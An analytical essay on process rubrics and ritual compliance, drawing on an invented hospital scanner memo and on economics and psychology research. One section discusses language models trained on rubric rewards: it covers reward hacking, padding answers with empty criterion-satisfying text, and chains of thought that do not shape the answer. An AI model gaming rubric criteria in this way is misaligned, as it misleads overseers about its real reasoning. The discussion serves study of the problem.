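# Box-Ticking and Performative Deliberation When Process Is Rewarded

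## What process rubrics reward and how compliance can be empty

A process rubric is a list of criteria for scoring how someone reached a decision, regardless of how the decision turned out. Common criteria are whether the decision maker set an objective, compared alternatives and considered what could go wrong. Employers and public bodies judge people this way in fields such as auditing, health care and intelligence analysis, and developers of language models have begun to train their systems on rubric scores.

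Evaluators usually see a form, a memo or a ticked checklist rather than the deliberation itself, and a person who knows the criteria can produce any of these on demand. Ritual compliance means producing the evidence a criterion requires without doing the work that evidence is supposed to show. For example, someone might list alternatives without comparing them, or copy a paragraph on risks from last year's paper.

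### Why evaluators look at process

A good decision can turn out badly, but people tend to judge decisions partly by their outcomes. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate fifteen medical decisions. In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die of it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The physician knew the same things in both versions, and the instructions asked the students to judge only the thinking. The sample was tiny, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication with 692 online participants,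 also found that outcomes affected the ratings.

Some results also come too late to help. An outcome may unfold over many years, as McCombs School of Business' *Strategic Decision Making* points out, but decision makers need to judge a decision when they make it. *Immediate Outcome Indicators in Perioperative Care*, a study of hospitals in Tanzania, questions whether final outcomes are always the right measure, because hospital death rates take time to compile, often rest on poor records and depend on many things outside the hospital. Other results are never known, such as what a scanner would have done for patients at a hospital that decided against one.

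An evaluator could instead compare each choice with the correct one, but only if the correct one is known. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) wanted to assess how language models sort insurance claims but had no answer key. Building one would have required consulting experts at some cost, and the result would have depended on which experts took part.

Process accountability means having to justify how one made a decision, and outcome accountability means having to answer for the result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes a long debate between supporters of each, although most real systems mix the two. Supporters of process accountability argue that it is unfair to hold people responsible for things outside their control, and that doing so rewards the lucky. Supporters of outcome accountability reply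 that people under pressure for results find ways to control what had seemed uncontrollable. They add that process accountability easily turns into bureaucratic ritual, in which employees follow the accepted procedure and then cite it as an excuse.

According to Baron and Hershey, a bad outcome can help an evaluator judge what the decision maker knew. This evidence is most useful when evaluators have little other information or when decision makers have a motive to mislead them. Rewarding people for a process that looks good gives them such a motive, so the case for ignoring outcomes gets weaker as more depends on the process score.

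Judging process also presupposes that the process helps. Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* states the assumption that better decisions bring better outcomes on average, though not every time. Often nobody has checked whether a particular step improves outcomes. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, which concerns Japan, gives the example of a CT scan of the liver before surgery for colon cancer. The scan is standard care, but no randomised trial has examined whether it is useful. A surgeon could order it sincerely and still not help the patient. The fault would then be in the criterion, which is a separate problem from ritual compliance.

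### The usual score

Evaluators commonly turn a rubric into a single number, the weighted share of criteria met:

R = sum(w_k s_k) / sum(w_k)

Here s_k is 1 if criterion k is met and 0 otherwise, and w_k is its weight. With five criteria of equal weight, a memo that omits only the risks scores 4/5, or 0.8. If the risks criterion has weight 3 and the other four have weight 1 each, the same memo scores 4/7, about 0.57.

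*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that also gives points for avoiding listed faults. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, combines criteria into graded scores before adding them up, and penalizes agents that break a strict criterion.

When a rubric adds up scores, a response that misses the critical item can make up the points on easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which deals largely with medical advice from language models, calls this compensation. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2024), consultants who sell a decision procedure, prefer a stricter rule in *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*. They list six requirements: a suitable frame, creative alternatives, clear values, reliable information, sound reasoning and commitment to action. They compare these to a chain and say the decision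 is no better than its weakest link. Under that rule, R becomes the lowest s_k, and the memo without risks scores 0.

### Two memos about a scanner

In an invented case, two hospitals are each considering whether to buy a scanner, and each board receives a memo. The rubric has five equally weighted criteria: the memo states objectives, sets out alternatives, names risks, cites evidence and gives reasons. These are close to what the British government expects of its own departments. Its list in *Publishing business cases* includes the objectives, the complete shortlist of options, their costs, benefits and risks, and the rationale for the preferred option.

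Suppose the two memos are word-for-word identical and both recommend buying. At one hospital, a group of staff who had not yet decided wrote the "open memo" as they worked through the question. At the other, an analyst wrote the "settled memo", starting a month after the head of radiology had agreed the purchase with the manufacturer.

| Criterion | Text in both memos | Work behind the open memo | Work behind the settled memo |
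|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Cut the wait for a scan from nine weeks to four | Staff set the target before they priced anything | The analyst picked a target that a new scanner would meet |
| Alternatives | Lease a scanner, or send patients to a nearby hospital | Staff compared the cost of each with buying | The analyst needed something under the heading |
| Risks | Demand may fall short; the machine may break down | Staff worked out how far demand could fall before leasing became cheaper | The analyst copied the risks from an older memo |
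| Evidence | Referral figures that point to 4,000 scans a year | Staff read the figures before choosing | The analyst looked for figures in favour of buying |
| Reasons | Buying is cheaper than leasing above 3,000 scans a year | The comparison produced the reason | The analyst found a reason to fit the purchase |

Both memos score 5 out of 5, so R = 1 for each. Changing the weights cannot separate them, because a memo that meets every criterion has a weighted share of 1 under any weights. The weakest-link rule also gives both memos 1. The problem is that all the criteria are presence-based, so a document meets them by including something, such as a risk or an alternative, regardless of its quality or use.

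Rubric writers can set stricter criteria. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether language models recognise the real problem in a piece of professional work, includes a guide to writing criteria. The guide recommends asking whether a response proposes a way to reduce a risk, rather than whether it predicts the risk, and avoiding "performative quantification". Such criteria would catch a lazy version of the settled memo, but a competent analyst could still satisfy them by writing a plan for each risk in an afternoon, with the purchase already agreed.

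Better scrutiny of the alternatives has the same limit. Spetzler and colleagues warn against "decoys", plainly inferior options added to make the favourite look good, and a reader who knows the market may spot one. But the settled memo includes leasing and referral, which are serious options.

The memos differ in the order of events, which a finished document does not show. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British guide to appraising public projects, puts rationale, objectives and appraisal ahead of the preferred option. An official can work in the reverse order and still file a document with every heading in place. But people often have a favourite before they start, and some remain willing to give it up, so the order alone does not show whether the deliberation was real.

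### What counts as deliberation

Deliberation means weighing considerations so that different considerations could have led to a different decision. If the referral figures had pointed to 2,000 scans a year, the staff behind the open memo would have recommended something other than buying, probably a lease. The other hospital would have bought the scanner anyway, and its analyst would have looked for another reason.

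Real deliberation may leave a first choice unchanged. The staff might have favoured buying from the first day, checked the figures ready to drop the idea if they were bad, and then bought. An evaluator who took the unchanged choice as proof that the deliberation was empty would penalise people for guessing well. A changed choice is also weak evidence of real deliberation, because a committee may abandon a purchase when the director no longer likes the idea and write up its reasons afterwards.

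Deliberation can change what people do even when they are forced into it. Spetzler and colleagues describe a company with oil sands in Alberta whose project team wanted to build extraction and refining together. The team grudgingly drew up more modest alternatives because the board insisted. The analysis then showed that the most value lay in extracting the oil and paying others to refine it, and the company went ahead with a smaller plan. This success story comes from people who sell the procedure, so it is weak evidence that the procedure works in general, but it is a fair example of a compulsory step changing a decision.

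The definition needs a limit, because almost any choice would change under some consideration. The head of radiology would surely have cancelled the order if the building had burned down. The considerations that matter are those of the kind the criterion names, within a range that was realistic at the time. Even then, whether a choice meets the definition is a matter of degree. Helzner measures something similar on a scale from random choice to always maximising expected utility (the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability). The measure concerns only how choices respond to probabilities and stakes, and Helzner draws no conclusion from it about the thinking behind them. Deliberation as defined here requires less consistency than always maximising expected utility, but the weighing must have some influence on the decision.

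### Three failures behind a good score

The record may describe a step that never happened. The settled memo would contain a false record if it said the analyst had asked the nearby hospital for a price when nobody had made the call. An auditor can catch this by checking the memo against outside evidence, such as a phone log or a written quotation.

An idle step, one that happened but could not affect the decision, is harder to find. If the analyst collects real quotations for a lease after the purchase has gone through, they will be in the file and an auditor will find nothing wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Decision-Based Evidence Making Necessarily Bad?* distinguishes evidence managers use to make or inform a decision from evidence they use to support one, and warns that subordinates shape evidence to suit what they think leaders expect.

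In a reader's comment under that article, Walter Blass recalls that in 1983 AT&T was considering buying a Philips telecommunications division. His strategic-planning group examined the deal and warned of serious risks. Someone inside the company advised him to go along because the vice-chairman was known to favour it. He refused, and AT&T bought the division anyway. This is one participant's memory, but if it is accurate, the group's honest analysis did not change the decision.

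Idle steps may be common. Feldman and March (1981) observed that organisations systematically gather more information than they use and still ask for more, which they attributed partly to the symbolic value of using information. Unused information does not by itself show that a process is ritual, because people who are deliberating also look things up and find them irrelevant.

Displaced effort is work that goes into what the rubric scores at the expense of what it omits. Formal models of incentives also predict this shift. Suppose the staff behind the open memo spend their last two weeks refining the section on risks and never ask whether the hospital can hire people to run the machine, because no criterion covers staffing. Everything in the memo is true, and every step in it could have changed the decision, but the decision may still be worse than it would have been without a rubric.

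False records and idle steps are both forms of ritual compliance, because they produce evidence of deliberation that did not take place. Displaced effort is not necessarily ritual compliance, because the work can be entirely real even though something nobody scored is neglected.

### Language models and rubric scores

The scanner problem recurs when developers train language models, which are programs that generate text, on rubric scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number called the reward, and training then makes outputs with high rewards more likely. This has worked best where software can check the output, as with code that must compile or a math problem with a known answer. Software can't check medical advice or purchasing memos this way, so developers use a rubric score as the reward.

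Training produces far more text than people could grade, so an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against criteria, usually does the scoring. Researchers also call the judge a verifier when its scores serve as the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a verifier that returns a 1 or a 0 for each criterion, and a weighted formula turns these scores into the reward. Empty compliance doesn't require an intention to deceive. If memos with a paragraph on risks score higher than memos without one, training makes such paragraphs more frequent, whether or not the model weighs the risks.

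A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. It looks like a direct record of process, and a rubric can score it. The instructions for generating rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) call for a criterion that checks the order whenever reasoning should come before the final answer. A judge can confirm from the text that the reasoning came first, but the reasoning may still have had no influence on the answer, like the alternatives in the settled memo.

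Some designs try to discourage reasoning for show. *ARBOR* (2026), a method for training AI systems that search for evidence, uses rubrics to score the search process and measures the correctness of the answer separately. Under its instructions, continuing to search or doubt once the evidence is sufficient scores low, and stopping too soon is not rewarded either.

Jansen (2026), in *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, goes further and makes the answer depend on the record. In the simplest version, the model weights a set of criteria, scores the options on them and returns only the highest-scoring one. But the model still supplies the weights and scores, and it could choose them to produce an answer it was already likely to give.

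## Why paying for visible process invites ritual

The analyst who wrote the settled memo did far less work than the staff who wrote the open memo and got the same score. How many others would do the same depends on how much work it saves and what happens if an auditor notices.

### When investigation pays

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for considering an alternative, and an hour of work costs an analyst the equivalent of 1 point. Investigating an alternative and writing it up takes 4 hours. Writing one up without investigating it takes half an hour. An auditor catches the empty version with probability 0.1 and imposes a penalty of P points. The two options are then worth:

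Investigation: 5 − 4 = 1

Empty version: 5 − 0.5 − 0.1P = 4.5 − 0.1P

Investigation is the better choice only if P is greater than 35, seven times what the criterion is worth. If auditors only cancel the 5 points, the empty version still averages 4 points, well ahead of investigation. Cancelling the points would work as a penalty only if auditors caught more than 70% of the empty versions.

The reward of 5 points appears in both lines and cancels out, so doubling it gives an analyst who is willing to fake alternatives no new reason to investigate them. In general, to deter faking, the penalty has to exceed the effort saved divided by the probability that an auditor catches the empty version.

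Very large penalties can deter honest analysts if auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors also wrongly condemn 5% of real investigations. Investigation is then worth 1 − 0.05P, and it beats the empty version only if P is greater than 70. But once P exceeds 20, an honest analyst is better off leaving the criterion blank, so no penalty works on its own. The employer would also have to raise the reward above 7.5 points to compensate honest analysts for the risk of a false accusation.

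Now suppose software can write the paragraph for almost nothing.

| Situation | Hours saved by faking | Probability of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing takes half an hour | 3.5 | 0.1 | Above 35 |
| Writing is free, but investigators still write their own | 4 | 0.1 | Above 40 |
| Writing is free for everyone | 3.5 | 0.1 | Above 35 |
| Writing is free for everyone, and auditors receive ten times as many write-ups | 3.5 | 0.01 | Above 350 |

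Making write-ups easier to produce barely changes the penalty by itself, because most of the effort saved by faking one came from skipping the investigation. The volume of text matters much more. If auditors can check only as many write-ups as before, a tenfold increase cuts the probability of detection to 0.01. Criteria worth few points also become worth faking. Nobody would spend half an hour inventing a paragraph for 0.4 points, but if the paragraph takes no effort, even 0.4 points is a gain unless the expected penalty is larger. A language model trained against a rubric is in this position from the start, since an extra paragraph takes it almost no effort.

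All of this assumes the analyst does not care whether leasing is better than buying. An analyst who valued the answer at more than 3.5 points would investigate even without an audit.

### Effort moves to what the employer measures

Paying for evidence can do harm even when workers care about the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides attention among several tasks. The worker enjoys working up to a limit, so an employer gets some effort even for a fixed wage. The employer can measure only some of the tasks and pays a wage of ax + b, where x is measured performance, a is the pay rate and b is fixed.

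Holmstrom and Milgrom's main illustration is a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would give up on curiosity, creative thinking and communication to concentrate on the basic skills tested, which would be displaced effort. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating, which is closer to a false record.

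They use the example of a building contractor to prove an extreme version of the opponents' point. A homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail or gives helpful advice. They assume that the job is worthless without this unmeasured work and that an hour on either task is equally tiring. Under a fixed wage, the contractor is happy to work up to some limit and doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on the unmeasured work, so the contractor spends every hour on speed and the job becomes worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

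If weighing the options takes the place of careful building and completing the memo takes the place of speed, the same proof implies that a hospital should not pay for rubric scores at all. But real tasks rarely compete so directly. In the more general case, with one task measured and the other not, the best rate of pay for the measured task is:

a = (B_1 − B_2 C_12 / C_22) / (1 + r v (C_11 − C_12² / C_22))

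B_1 is the value to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured task, and B_2 is the value of slightly more effort on the unmeasured one. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and v is the amount of random noise in the measure. C_11 and C_22 show how quickly extra effort on each task becomes more costly to the worker, and C_12 shows how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other.

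When the tasks compete for the same hours, C_12 is positive and the best rate of pay falls, and can even become negative. When work on one task makes the other easier, C_12 is negative and the best rate rises. For a process rubric, the sign of C_12 depends on whether writing down alternatives helps people weigh them or uses up the time they would have spent weighing them. The mathematics can't settle that, and the answer probably varies with the form, since a forty-page template takes far more time away from thinking than a one-line prompt.

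Holmstrom and Milgrom's model mostly concerns honest effort and noisy measurement, but they add in a note that a worker might instead manipulate the measure. If the manipulation wastes resources, the employer should set pay by weighing that waste against the real effort the pay encourages. Ritual compliance fits this description, since half an hour spent on an empty paragraph produces nothing the employer wants.

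Their other remedy is to split the work. One employee gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest, with weak ones. A hospital could pay a clerk to compile the file and stop scoring the people who choose the scanner. Those people would have more time to think, but the file would be even weaker evidence of how they chose.

### When evidence separates people

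A document can still be informative if it is harder for careless people to produce than for careful people. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, models this idea with employers who can observe applicants' education but not their productivity. In the example, some applicants produce 1 and the rest produce 2, and education doesn't make anyone more productive. A level of education y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2.

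Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants skip the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive applicants get it if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. At a threshold of 1.5, a less productive applicant nets 0.5 with the education and 1 without it, while a more productive applicant nets 1.25 with it and 1 without it. Employers can then tell from education alone which applicants are more productive.

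With a lower threshold, everyone may get the education. Suppose employers assume that anyone without it is less productive, and pay everyone else the average product. If half the applicants are less productive, the average is 1.5, and even they get the education as long as y* is below 0.5. (The general condition is y* < 1 − q, where q is the share of less productive applicants.) Employers learn nothing from the education, but every applicant is better off getting it. Spence concludes that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". This can happen even if education costs both groups the same, whereas separating them requires a difference in cost.

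Listing an alternative takes a careful and a careless analyst about the same effort, so if a criterion requires only that, every memo will eventually include one. Requiring a dated quotation from a leasing company separates them better, because staff who have looked into leasing already have one, while an analyst who hasn't must get one or forge it. When writing is easy, the difference in effort disappears for anything a person can make up at a desk, but a real quotation still has to come from the leasing company. Requiring longer memos is a poor substitute. Spence shows that raising the threshold beyond the level needed for separation uses up resources without improving the sorting.

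Applying Spence's model to a process rubric is too optimistic in two ways. Employers in the model discover how productive people are after hiring them, and they revise their beliefs if education turns out to mean nothing. Evaluators of process often have no results to check against, so they may go on trusting an uninformative paragraph for years. Also, a quotation shows only that someone asked for a price, and asking may have contributed nothing to the decision.

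### Watching the decision instead of the result

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that when an employer watches an expert more closely, the expert's decision can get worse. The expert in the paper wants only to look capable. Neither the expert nor the employer knows whether the expert is capable, and the employer judges from whatever it can see.

In Prat's example, the true state of the world is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and half of all experts are able. Able experts always recognise state 1, but in state 0 their private observation is no better than a coin toss. Other experts' observations are no better than a coin toss in either state. Observing 1 is therefore evidence that an expert is able, since 3/5 of experts who observe 1 are able, compared with 1/3 of those who observe 0.

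If the employer sees only whether the recommendation turned out right, the expert does best by following the observation, and is right 5/8 of the time. In a second case, the employer also sees the recommendation and expects experts to report honestly.

| True state | Employer's belief that the expert is able after recommending 1 | After recommending 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

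Recommending 1 never looks worse than recommending 0 and sometimes looks much better, so an expert who observed 0 recommends 1 anyway. Recommendations then no longer depend on what experts observed and are right only half the time, and the employer learns nothing about which experts are able.

The same could happen in the scanner case. Suppose the board believes that good planners are quick to spot rising demand. Staff who find signs of falling demand might recommend buying anyway, because the board expects a good planner to say that. An auditor checking whether they did the research would find that they had, even though they ignored it in their recommendation.

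Disclosure doesn't always have this effect. It leads to conformity when one answer sounds much cleverer than the other. If able experts in Prat's example also recognised state 0 at least three-quarters of the time, observing 0 would be less embarrassing. Experts would then report honestly with the employer watching, and the employer would learn more about them than from results alone.

Whether experts conform also depends on whether the employer ever sees the result. "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure," Prat writes, and the more often results are visible, the more openness about decisions an employer can allow. Prat gives health system reform as a hard case, because the public sees the provisions immediately but waits years for the effects. This is a problem for process accountability, because late results are a common reason for judging process but also make it safest for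 experts to conform.

The evidence Prat offers is suggestive at best. Lakonishok and colleagues found signs that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professionals monitored the pension funds more closely and talked to their managers about investment strategy. Mutual fund investors mostly looked at yearly returns. This pattern fits Prat's model, but the two kinds of fund could differ in other ways. Later research tested related ideas on transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings. The model also concerns visible decisions rather than visible reasoning, so applying it to a rubric means also assuming that some ways of reasoning sound cleverer than others. That seems likely enough when the rubric lists them.

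### Procedures adopted for legitimacy

Spence and Prat assume an evaluator who wants to know the truth, but Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, describe organisations where perhaps nobody is checking closely. Researchers kept finding organisations in which people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspections too vague to be useful. These findings did not fit the standard theory that organisations have formal procedures to coordinate complex work.

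Meyer and Rowan's explanation starts with shared beliefs about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or an accepted accounting method. They call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted without checking whether the procedures work. An organisation that adopts the procedures gains legitimacy, resources and protection against accusations of negligence, and is more likely to survive, whether or not the procedures improve its work. Following them closely can interfere with the work, but the organisation would lose outside support if it dropped them. It therefore keeps the procedures but allows the work to be done differently. This lasting gap between formal procedures and what members do is called decoupling. Managers maintain it by inspecting less and relying on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

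If a funder starts to require a business case for every scanner, a hospital might set up an appraisal office to write them while heads of department go on choosing machines as before. The appraisal staff may be conscientious, and nobody has to plan a deception. In the audit calculation, the probability of detection was 0.1. A decoupled organisation has little reason to let it get even that high, because a thorough inspection would expose the gap between its business cases and its actual decisions, and put its funding at risk.

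If the theory is right, ritual will grow as outsiders demand more procedure, even if no individual has much to gain from faking. Meyer and Rowan left much of this for others to test. According to a summary by the podcast Talking About Organizations, the research agenda they proposed includes how far organisational control leads to ritual conformity.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, is sceptical that outside auditors can solve this problem. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* traces the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability. Medical, environmental, quality and teaching audits joined the traditional financial kind. An audit becomes a ritual when auditors check that the files are in order and organisations respond by improving the files. For example, an auditor who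 asked for business cases at the imagined hospital would find a well-written one for every machine.

Power (2000), in *The audit society - second thoughts*, concedes that many of the claims in this broad thesis needed more empirical support and that researchers still had to show the audit explosion was not just British. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, returns to criticisms about how these effects persist and answers them with a model of the audit trail, the records an organisation keeps so that others can check it.

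### The case for compulsory display

People sometimes forget to consider alternatives, and a compulsory heading reminds them. A compulsory step helped the oil sands team in Alberta find a better plan. Even an analyst who means to write an empty paragraph on leasing has to think about leasing for half an hour, and may notice that the price is surprisingly low. This benefit disappears if software writes the paragraph and nobody reads it.

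Practice may also make real investigation faster. If an analyst who has investigated a dozen alternatives knows whom to call and now needs two hours rather than four, faking saves only 1.5 hours, and the penalty needed to deter it falls from above 35 points to above 15. But faking also gets easier with practice, particularly once someone has saved a template. A rule meant to build the habit of investigating therefore has to deter faking early, before people get practice at it.

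The political theorist Jon Elster made a subtler argument about what he called the civilising force of hypocrisy. In a public debate, people who want something for selfish reasons usually have to defend it in terms of the common good. Elster argued that this pretence constrains them. A principle that matches their interests too neatly arouses suspicion, so they have to choose one that fits less well. Once they have appealed to it, they can't easily abandon it when it works against their interests.

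In the settled memo, for example, the stated reason for buying holds only above 3,000 scans a year. Suppose the referral figures drop to 2,000 before the board signs the contract. The head of radiology would then have to give a new argument to people who have read the old one, and might have to accept a lease. Nobody sincerely weighed the options when the memo was written, but the hospital's choice now depends on the number of scans, which is a large part of what deliberation was supposed to achieve.

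Elster's argument holds only if an audience remembers the stated reason and can compare it with the facts, so a memo that is filed unread constrains nobody. The constraint is also strongest on choices that are hard to defend in public. Buying a scanner is easy to defend, and a practised advocate may quickly find another respectable reason.

The theories that predict ritual also allow that rewarding visible process can improve the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best reward for visible work rises when that work makes the invisible work easier, as a reminder or a good template might. Spence's example assumes that education is unproductive, but he notes that it need not be. If writing about risks makes people better at spotting them, a requirement that everyone meets can be useful even though it no longer distinguishes one person from another. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations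 of the audit society*, argues that auditing does not inherently destroy value and may add some.

### Conditions for ritual and for improvement

The theories predict the most ritual where evidence of work takes much less effort to produce than the work itself, auditors rarely look beyond the document, and results arrive too late to reflect badly on anyone. Funders and regulators add to it when they want to see a procedure but don't care what it changes. A strong reward makes it worse if the scored work takes time away from thinking.

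It also matters whether people know the criteria in advance. Patil and colleagues point out that in most experiments on process accountability, participants did not know what their evaluators counted as a good procedure. People in that position tend to think more thoroughly, because they have to be ready for any objection. Members of an organisation usually know what their evaluators like, and Patil and colleagues suspect that these members settle for whatever will be acceptable. A published rubric removes most of the uncertainty that encourages thorough thinking.

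Improvement is more likely where the evidence is a by-product of real work and hard to fake, such as a supplier's quotation. It is also more likely where people want the right answer but tend to forget a step, since they only need a reminder. Someone who has already promised the contract to a manufacturer needs a motive to reconsider, and only a reader who can challenge the reasons or a result that will come to light provides one.

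Prat would sometimes keep a recommendation from the employer, while Elster's mechanism works only if people have to defend their reasons in public. They disagree because they assume different audiences. Prat's employer infers ability from the recommendation and its result, and cannot examine the expert's private observation, whereas Elster's audience can test the reason given. A hospital board that understands referral figures may therefore improve a decision by demanding to see the reasoning, while a board that doesn't understand them will tend to reward staff for recommending what it expected.

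## Experiments on people who must justify their reasoning

Psychologists usually study process accountability by telling volunteers that they will have to explain how they reached a judgment, then checking how good the judgment is. A comparison group is held accountable for accuracy instead. Many experiments lack a third group that isn't held accountable at all, so if the process group does better, researchers can't tell whether having to explain helped or the pressure for results did harm.

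### Simple and complex judgments

In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to make probability judgments about other people's attitudes. Those in the process condition expected an interview about how they had made their judgments, while those in the outcome condition could earn money for accuracy. According to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), process accountability did not make these judgments more accurate overall. In the first experiment it improved calibration, which is good when things people call 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. In the second it improved discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones. People under process accountability also used irrelevant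 information more often, perhaps because they wanted an answer ready for any question.

The benefit of process accountability may depend on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) report three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability consistently led to better judgments than outcome accountability in what they call elemental tasks, where each cue adds a fixed amount to the right answer. It had no such advantage in configural tasks, where the effect of one cue depends on the others.

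De Langhe and colleagues explain this by the two ways people make such judgments. People can work out how much each cue matters and add up the effects, or they can remember similar cases. Having to justify their reasoning makes them better at adding up the cues but does not change their use of similar cases. Adding up the cues gives the right answer only in elemental tasks.

Patil and colleagues cite research by de Langhe and colleagues as evidence that outcome accountability improved performance on configural tasks. In their abstract, de Langhe and colleagues claim only that process accountability lost its advantage on these tasks, and Hoffmann and colleagues also describe the result as no difference.

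Hoffmann and colleagues compared people who had to justify their judgments with people who did not. In their first experiment, 144 people in Berlin learned to judge how poisonous pictured bugs were from four features, such as leg length and number of spots. The features interacted, so remembering similar bugs worked better than adding up the effects of each feature. After 20 of the 250 practice judgments, chosen at random, one group had to explain the judgment well enough for another person to reproduce it. Clearer explanations gave them a better chance of winning a €50 voucher. A second group stated how much each feature contributed to those judgments, and a third did neither.

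The researchers expected that people who had to justify their judgments would be more likely to add up cues, and would therefore be less accurate. They found no sign of either effect. On a scale from 0 to 50, the typical error on new bugs was 6.2 for people who had justified their judgments, 5.7 for people who had divided them up and 5.5 for the rest. The data were more than five times as likely if the groups did not differ than if they did.

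A second experiment, with 110 people in Basel, used an elemental task, in which justification was expected to help. The typical error on new bugs was 6.2 with justification and 5.8 without it. The data were about eleven times as likely if justification had no effect as if it improved accuracy.

Justifying a judgment made people slightly less confident in it, but their confidence recovered on the next judgment. The researchers scored the explanations by how much information they contained. These scores had no reliable relation to accuracy in either experiment (correlations of −0.03 and 0.16), so a rubric that rewarded informative explanations would not have picked out the people who judged best.

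Everyone in these experiments earned points for accuracy, so nobody was under pure process accountability. Twenty explanations may also have been too few to change how people judged. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest another reason their results differ from those of de Langhe and colleagues. Outcome accountability may have made people worse at elemental tasks, in which case the process group looked good only by comparison.

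### Combining the experiments

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments from seven papers, with 1,080 participants in total. On average, people did slightly better under outcome accountability than under process accountability, by 0.09 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.21 in favour of outcome accountability to 0.03 in favour of process accountability, so the difference could easily be chance.

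The average combined opposite results for complex and simple tasks. Outcome accountability was better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments with complex tasks, while process accountability was better by 0.96 in the three with simple tasks, which is a very large effect for a psychology experiment. Sharon and colleagues suggest that attending to one's own procedure takes mental effort, which people can spare on a simple task but which overloads them on a complex one.

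This only partly agrees with the individual studies. De Langhe and colleagues also found that process accountability did better on simple tasks, but they found no difference on complex ones, where Sharon and colleagues found an advantage for outcome accountability. Sharon and colleagues included only one of De Langhe's experiments, in which 87 people predicted how popular different phones would be, and classified it as complex. They left out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because the paper lacked the necessary figures and they could not reach its authors. The bug experiments, which are also not among the nine, found no benefit from justification even in an additive task, but they compared it with no justification rather than with outcome accountability.

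Complexity also can't explain most of the disagreement among the experiments. Sharon and colleagues attribute 96% of the variation in results to real differences between experiments rather than chance. The figure was still 92% within the complex group and 84% within the simple group. The classification is also debatable, since the two raters gave thinking up ideas for new products the lowest possible complexity score.

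The paper also shows signs of carelessness. Its table of studies lists the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for a forecasting tournament and for one part of an unrelated computer simulation, which is probably a copying mistake. The text describes all nine experiments as laboratory work, but the tournament ran online over ten months. The tournament also supplied 422 of the participants, so the result for complex tasks depends heavily on it.

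### Thinking harder or defending a position

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research on accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares about the process and has a legitimate reason to ask. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

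In an experiment published in 1983, Tetlock gave people the evidence in a murder case, and they tended to give too much weight to whatever they read first. People who were told before reading that they would have to justify their verdict did not show this bias, but those told only afterwards did.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested a broader model in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. The model predicts that people who know their audience's views, and have not yet taken a position, will move towards those views because it takes little effort. People who don't know the audience's views have to anticipate objections from several sides, so they think more carefully about the question. People who have already committed to a position put their effort into justifying it, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. The results supported all three predictions.

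In the scanner example, the analyst who wrote the settled memo would be bolstering and, if asked for better reasons, would have listed more reasons to buy. The extra research might be real, but it would be an idle step. A reader who scored the memo on the number and quality of its arguments could easily mistake this effort for deliberation.

Even people who don't know which option their audience prefers may know what kind of reasoning it likes, as they do under a published rubric. *Do the Right Thing*, which reports an experiment simulating an advertising meeting, describes a related problem called policy bolstering. Research staff at an agency tend to favour the quantitative methods their supervisors like, while creative staff favour empathy and personal judgment. Asking both groups to justify their responses can make each more attached to its own way of deciding and make agreement harder.

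An employer could prevent bolstering by asking for reasons before anyone has a favourite option, but it would have to know when people start to favour one. Memos are often due long after people have made up their minds.

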